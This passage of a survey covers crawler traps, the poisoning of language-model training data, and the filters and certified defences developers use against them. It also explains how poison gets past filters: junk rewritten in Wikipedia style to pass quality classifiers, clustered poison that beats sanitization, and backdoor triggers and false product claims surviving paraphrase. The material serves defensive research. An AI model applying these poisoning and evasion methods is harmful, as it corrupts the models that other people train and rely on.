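LightShed also gives each image a detection score, which could help a developer discard suspicious images.

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), which deals with similar protections against AI editing, describes a disadvantage artists can't easily avoid. They have to choose the protective changes before they publish an image, usually by testing them on one model, while anyone who copies the image can later clean it with newer software and use a different model.

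### Consent, server costs and collateral damage

Site owners justify crawler traps mainly by pointing out that many bots ignore robots.txt, which cannot block them. *Nepenthes tarpit* (2025), whose author bans all bots from the site in robots.txt, argues that only bots that ignore the file have anything to fear. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports that compliance varies. In Silvers' experiment, ClaudeBot fetched robots.txt about 245,000 times, while GPTBot fetched it five times and Meta's most active bot only once. These counts don't prove that any of them broke a rule, since Silvers wanted bots to visit, but a crawler that rarely checks the file may miss a new restriction.

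Crawlers also cost site owners money. LWN, a small Linux news site, has more than 750,000 items in its archive, and several bots repeatedly downloading all of them can overwhelm it with traffic. According to *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025), even well-behaved crawlers can disrupt small organisations. One of them, the Community Science Institute, offers its data to everyone but has to block AI crawlers to keep its server usable for people. *Webmaster! It's time to serve slop to AI crawlers* (2026) criticises Meta's and Anthropic's bots for sending waves of pointless requests. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Crawlers Are Reshaping The Web, Threatening Quality Of Online Information* (2026) reports that some publishers also lose readers and advertising income because AI tools answer questions without sending users to the original site.

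The argument from consent doesn't justify every trap, because some can feed junk to crawlers that follow every rule they find. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that the robots.txt rules of the Nepenthes maze they studied allowed crawlers in. Poison Fountain's server returned generated text for every address, including the one where a crawler would look for robots.txt.

Critics also object to harming bystanders, which TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* calls a huge risk. If poisoning works, people who rely on AI for search or summaries will get worse answers, whether or not they approve of how companies collect data. Public archives and small developers may suffer more than large companies. Common Crawl has already stored thousands of junk pages, and DFRLab expects the next open-weights models to be especially exposed because they are likely to use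 public crawls without rigorous filtering.

*AI Data Poisoning* (2025) predicts an arms race in which crawlers become stealthier, traps become more convincing, and both sides waste energy. One reader commented that Cloudflare might mistake real people for bots, particularly those using privacy tools that hide their location. Accurate decoys would at least limit the harm to people who land on them by mistake. Wilkowski doubts that manipulating AI systems counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

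Developers mainly respond that they clean their data before training. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?* ("How does AI poisoning work?"), a Russian summary of an English-language article, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged attempts to poison its crawlers' data, but that most large AI companies rarely discuss the subject. A Monash University researcher told AdNews that developers will accept some poisoned text from Reddit because the rest is so useful.

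No published study has measured a loss of accuracy in a deployed model due to crawler traps, Poison Fountain or Nightshade. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced junk text into a training corpus but did not train a model on it. Outsiders would struggle to measure the effect on a commercial model, because they don't know which pages its developer kept and can't train a second copy of the model without those pages.

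## Filtering out irrelevant data, and what it costs

Developers of open corpora throw away most of what Common Crawl collects. To measure how much, Mohri and colleagues ran standard filters over their sample of about 670 million tokens. They applied the first three filters in the table separately. The last two are complete pipelines, named after the public corpora they reproduce.

| Filter | Tokens left |
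|---|---|
| English-language filter alone | 28.2% |
| Repetition rule alone | 45.3% |
| Stop-word rule alone | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

The rules reject much of the same text. If the first three worked independently, only 6.4% of text (0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504) would pass all three. RefinedWeb uses those three and several more, yet it keeps twice as much.

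### Rules for language, repetition and layout

The language filter is usually a small classifier built with fastText, a program that sorts text by the words and word fragments it contains. It gives each page a probability of being English, and many pipelines discard pages that score below 0.65. Most of the discarded text is in other languages, which a developer building a multilingual model would want to keep. A page of hash codes should also score low, but shuffling the words on an English page should hardly change its score, because the page still contains the same words.

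The repetition rule splits a page into lines, paragraphs and short word sequences, then rejects the page if too many of them are duplicates. This catches text that repeats within a page, but not random strings, which almost never repeat. It also misses a press release copied to ten thousand sites, because it checks each page separately.

The stop-word rule requires a page to contain at least two of eight very common words, such as "the". This removes keyword lists, tables of codes and much foreign-language text. Markov chain output passes easily because it has roughly the same word frequencies as the text it imitates. An attacker who knows the rule can satisfy it by adding two of the listed words.

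The order of these steps affects how long filtering takes. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, recommends running the English filter last because it is the slowest. In that pipeline, the other rules removed 76% of the pool and the English filter removed only another 2.5%, presumably because the stop-word rule had already caught most non-English pages.

Other rules look at layout. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, compared more than 50 statistics between a better and a worse set of pages to find useful cut-offs. They kept three new rules, which reject a page if

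- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation
- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together these filters removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%. An older rule from C4, which drops every line without closing punctuation, was also tested. It improved one test more than any other single C4 rule, but it was left out because it removed about 30% of the tokens. Another C4 rule discards any page with a curly bracket, which must remove many pages containing computer code.

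A meaningless page passes all these rules if it has complete sentences in paragraphs of normal length.

### Deduplication

Exact copies are easy to find, but many web pages are near-copies that differ in a date or a menu. FineWeb finds these with MinHash, a method that breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences, converts each sequence into a number with a hash function, and keeps only the smallest number. If two documents share a fraction s of all their distinct sequences, the chance that their smallest numbers match is also s.

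One match could be luck, so the program repeats this with 112 different hash functions, arranged in 14 groups of eight. It treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any group. The probability of that is

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The program has a more than 99.9% chance of identifying two documents as duplicates if they share 90% of their sequences. The chance is 77% if they share 75%, and only 5% if they share 50%. The program then keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates.

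Removing more duplicates does not always improve the data. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all of their 96 web crawls, starting with the newest. This deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls, and a model trained on the result was hardly better than one trained without deduplication. To find out why, they took a crawl from 2013 and trained one model on the 31 billion surviving tokens and another on 171 billion tokens from the deleted text, after removing duplicates within it. The model trained on the deleted text was better. The surviving text had more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

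Removing duplicates across crawls can raise the share of junk in a dataset, because a good page tends to stay online and appear in crawl after crawl, while a page of generated junk may never appear again in the same form. Suppose a collection has 900 ordinary documents, which are three copies each of 300 pages, and 100 junk documents that are all different. Deduplication leaves 300 ordinary documents and 100 junk ones, so the junk share rises from 10% to 25%. FineWeb's final version therefore removes duplicates only within each crawl. Deduplication works well against an attacker who publishes one page many times, but poorly against a program that writes a new page for every request.

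### Quality classifiers

The last stage scores every remaining page. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a fastText classifier on about 200,000 good documents and 200,000 ordinary web pages. The good documents were example answers written for instruction tuning and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The researchers kept the 10% of pages that most resembled the good documents, which produced the 3.8-trillion-token DCLM-Baseline corpus.

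FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of FineWeb, uses a classifier that takes more compute to run. Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They trained a much smaller model to predict those ratings and kept the pages it scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on small language models, used fastText instead because it takes far less compute to run.

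A quality classifier can reject gibberish that has passed the simpler rules, but style also affects its scores. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three classifiers, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from failing to passing. An attacker could rewrite irrelevant text in the same way to help it pass the filter.

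The ratings that these classifiers imitate may also be too high. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gave 100 pages to human annotators, who scored them 0.77 points lower on average than the language model did. The two researchers had picked the pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. All three classifiers also read at most 512 tokens at once, so junk further down a long page doesn't affect its score unless the developer scores the page in pieces.

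Nearly all of these filters accept or reject a whole document, so a short comment on a good article gets through with it. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction, treating sites with open comment forms as riskier, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to find newly added text. These measures would not stop someone who fills their own website with junk.

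### When filtering raises the poison share

Removing most of the junk isn't enough if the filter removes even more of the good text. If a fraction j of the junk and a fraction g of everything else survive, a poison share of α becomes

α_after = αj / (αj + (1 − α)g)

In the tests of crawler traps described earlier, the C4 filters passed 15.3% of ordinary crawled pages, 3.6% of pages from the Nepenthes maze and 50.8% of prose from Poison Fountain. If a trap's output made up 1% of the data before filtering, its share after filtering would fall to 0.24% for the maze but rise to 3.2% for Poison Fountain. Part of that rise occurs because the filters remove non-English pages, which dilute the junk but are of little use to a developer who wants an English model.

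### What filtering gained

DataComp-LM is a benchmark for comparing filters. Everyone starts from the same crawled text and uses the same training program, so differences between the finished models should come mainly from the data. The table shows results for models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 28.8 billion tokens. The score is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100.

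| Filter added to the RefinedWeb rules | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Keep the pages ranked highest by their links | 26.1 |
| Remove pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Ask a language model whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Keep text that a small language model predicts well | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

Some classifiers used to filter pages did worse than using no classifier, although Li and colleagues could do only limited testing of how much scores vary between runs. With models of 7 billion parameters, their classifier gave a score of 41.0. A classifier trained with Wikipedia as its good examples gave 35.7, less than the 36.9 of the published RefinedWeb corpus, which uses no such classifier. Keeping the best 20% of pages instead of the best 10% had a smaller effect than the choice of good examples, lowering the score from 41.0 to 38.7.

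Better filtering also saved computation. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.3% on MMLU after training on 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, and 37.3% after training on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Li and colleagues then trained a model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline, which scored 64%. Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times the computation, but it also differed in other ways.

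Penedo and colleagues compared FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens of each. The educational filter raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Running the filter's classifier took 6,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, less than the 7,300 hours that Li and colleagues estimate for training one 7-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens.

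However, the model trained on FineWeb was better at predicting social-media posts and ordinary web pages, while the one trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at Wikipedia and academic papers. The filter also reduced the proportion of text about business, entertainment and travel. Whether a page is irrelevant depends on what the model is for, but these classifiers mostly score pages by how closely they resemble an exam or a textbook.

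*CuraWeb* (2026) reports a quality score of 0.521 for its corpus, against 0.457 for Dolma 3, 0.448 for DCLM and 0.392 for Nvidia's Nemotron-CC. Removing pages with similar meaning raised the score only from 0.300 to 0.302, while filtering pages by value raised it to 0.436. The score is the project's own rating of documents, so it is weaker evidence than the accuracy of a trained model. The paper also reports that CuraWeb retained 43% of high-quality documents on computing, mathematics and physics, compared with 36% for DCLM and 26% for Nemotron-CC. By that measure, even careful filtering discards more than half of the good pages in these subjects.

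Some of that loss may be avoidable. According to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), the Nemotron-CC project found that it could stop applying the older rules to pages its classifiers had already selected. This kept more text without making the trained models worse.

### The case against heavy filtering

All these gains come from comparisons in which the developer had far more text than training used. In DataComp-LM's main tests with 7-billion-parameter models, the pool held 7.85 trillion tokens and each model was trained on 138 billion. A filter could discard 98% of the pool and still leave enough text to train the model without repeating any.

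Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed that filtering can reduce accuracy when a model trains on the remaining data many times. They trained models to match pictures with captions, using a pool of 128 million pairs. A standard filter kept the 10% of pairs whose captions best fitted the pictures. Filtering raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when training covered 128 million pairs, counting repeats, so that the model saw each filtered pair ten times. Beyond about 450 million, or 35 views of each filtered pair, the unfiltered pool gave better results.

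They describe the value of a repeated example with a half-life. The exponent b, which determines how quickly the error falls as the model sees more data, shrinks with each repetition:

b after k repetitions = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

An example's usefulness halves after τ repetitions, so a mediocre new example eventually becomes more useful than an excellent one the model has seen many times. The best filter therefore depends on the compute budget. In the shortest runs, keeping the top 10% to 20% of pairs worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. In the longest runs, the order was reversed.

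Mohri and colleagues found the same for language models, even with no filter at all. They trained models of several sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each of the five filtered versions in the first table of this section, continuing until more passes over the data stopped improving the loss. With 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample gave a higher loss than the first four filtered sets at every length of training. With 330 million or more, it eventually gave a lower loss than all five. Its lowest loss, 3.37, came from the one-billion-parameter model.

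The DCLM-Baseline filter left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, which might have made the comparison unfair. The researchers repeated the test with 100 million tokens of filtered text, and the unfiltered sample still did better. Scores on question-answering tests followed roughly the same pattern as the loss but were noisier.

The result requires a great deal of computation. For a one-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass when the pool held 670 million tokens, three passes when it held 2 billion and ten when it held 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extrapolating to the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text collected before 2023, the researchers estimated that the unfiltered pool would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOP. They cite a 2025 estimate that the largest training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2,000 times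 less, and a forecast that they will reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

This is a very long extrapolation, since the full pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest one they tested. For one projection they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, which at 10³⁰ FLOP means a model with about 17 trillion parameters making 42 passes through the pool. For the other they assumed four passes, which would require about 170 trillion parameters. Both projections compare the pool only with RefinedWeb, not with the stricter DCLM-Baseline. The old crawls also contained little machine-written text and predate all the crawler traps described in the previous section.

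At present budgets, filtering is still worthwhile for most developers. A developer who has used up the good text in a small language or a specialist subject may already do better with a looser filter, but those corpora are also the easiest for an attacker to flood.

### What quality classifiers select

It seems natural to assume that a classifier trained on good examples finds similar text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, argue that it mainly avoids bad text. An ideal classifier gives a document x the score

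s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good is how likely such a document is in the good set, and p_web is how likely it is in the crawl. Suppose one kind of page makes up 4% of the good set and 2% of the crawl. Another makes up 1% of the good set and 0.1% of the crawl. The first scores 0.67 and the second 0.91, so the classifier prefers the second although it is four times rarer in the good set.

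Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on web data selected with increasingly strict filters. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on school science questions. But for most of the good sets they tried, the models' loss on the good set itself fell and then rose, in some cases above that of a model trained on the unselected crawl. Training on the selected web pages could even give better accuracy than training directly on the good set. They explain that the good set also contains weak documents that look like ordinary web text, and the classifier gives pages of that kind low scores.

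This is encouraging for removing familiar web junk. New kinds of junk may be harder to remove, because the classifier learned to reject what was common in the crawl its ordinary examples came from.

A filter can also do harm if false pages pass more easily than true ones. Mohri and colleagues derive a condition for this from their model of how similar pages determine an answer. If P is the probability of the right answer before filtering, and r is the share of wrong pages that pass divided by the share of right pages that pass, the probability afterwards is

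P_after = P / (P + (1 − P)r)

In the earlier example, 90 pages named Paris as the capital of France and 210 named Copenhagen, so P was 30%. A filter that passes wrong pages half as often as right ones raises P to 46%. If the wrong pages are better written and pass 20% more often than the right ones, P falls to 26%.

### Outlier removal with a guarantee

None of the filters above comes with a proof that an attacker can't get past it. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated a limit on the damage an attacker could do to simpler models. Their defender represents each example as a list of numbers, such as word counts, and averages the examples in each class. It discards any example too far from its class average and trains a linear classifier on the rest.

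Any poison that survives filtering must lie within the accepted region, so it is possible to search that region for the worst case. One algorithm repeatedly finds the accepted example that would give the current classifier the highest loss, adds it to the training data and updates the classifier. The final loss is an approximate upper limit on the loss any attack could cause. This limit assumes that the dataset is large and that discarding unusual clean examples does little harm.

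The limit was low for two image tasks, including telling handwritten 1s from 7s. But on film reviews, adding 3% poison could raise the error rate from 12% to 23% despite the filter. The data for each review includes counts for thousands of possible words, which probably gives an attacker more room to do damage while staying near the average.

In practice the defender usually has to calculate the averages from data that already contains the poison. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) exploited this in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They placed poisoned examples close together, so that each one had similar neighbours and looked normal. They also used an optimisation that excluded any example the defence would reject. With 3% poison, they raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of the film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Their attacks got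 past several kinds of outlier detection, while older attacks that ignored the defence failed.

### Voting among separate models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee against poisoning that doesn't depend on recognising the poisoned examples. The defender uses a hash of each training example to assign it to one of several groups, trains a separate model on each group, and combines the models' predictions by vote. An added example ends up in only one group, so it can change only one vote, whatever it contains.

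Suppose nine models vote on an email, and seven call it legitimate and two call it spam. An attacker who adds two examples to the training data can turn at most two votes, which leaves a majority of five to four. Three examples could produce four to five. The result is therefore certified against two added examples. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the certificate covers the largest whole number r for which

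n₁ − r > n₂ + r

The certificate guarantees that the poison didn't change this particular answer, but the answer may still be wrong, since seven models can agree on a wrong one. Identical copies have the same hash and go to the same group, so ten thousand copies of one page can affect only one vote.

On MNIST, the method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images, or about 0.8% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, it certified at least half against nine added images, or about 0.02%.

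This defense is impractical for language-model pretraining. Tolerating r poisoned documents requires at least 2r + 1 groups, with one model per group, even if every model votes the same way. To tolerate the 250 documents used in the backdoor experiments, a developer would need 501 models. Each would train on only 7.6 billion tokens of a 3.8-trillion-token corpus, and the developer would have to run all 501 to produce each word. If 1% of the corpus were poisoned, or 22.6 million documents, the developer would need more than 45 million models, each trained on about 50 documents.

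Text generation adds another difficulty because a written answer needs a vote for every token, and the guarantee for the whole answer is only as strong as the guarantee for its closest vote. Votes will often be close, since several words would work equally well.

### Rewriting web pages

Rewriting pages with a language model removes gibberish much more reliably than fluent claims. Graf and colleagues tested this by adding four kinds of poison to pages that had already passed all the quality filters. They split each page into paragraphs of up to 225 words and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia.

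| Added text | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a word-for-word copy of the question | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Trigger phrase attached to the harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company's product is better than another's | 65.3% |

Few of the trigger phrases remained after paraphrasing, so paraphrasing would weaken many backdoors. But it usually keeps a paragraph's meaning, including any false claims, and it can't make irrelevant text relevant.

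The test used short insertions in otherwise normal pages, so the rewriting model could drop the insertion and paraphrase the rest. It doesn't cover pages that are entirely nonsense, like those from a crawler trap. A model might turn such a page into well-formed but equally meaningless sentences, which would be harder for a later filter to catch.

The order of filtering and rewriting therefore matters. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that earlier projects rewrote only text that had already passed a filter. A developer who rewrites first would give every page, including junk, the encyclopedic style that raises its quality score.

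Filtering before rewriting also saves money. A language model uses roughly 2 floating-point operations per parameter to read a token and another 2 to write one, while training on a token uses about 6. If the rewriting model is as large as the model being trained, rewriting the whole corpus takes about two-thirds as much compute as one pass of training on it.
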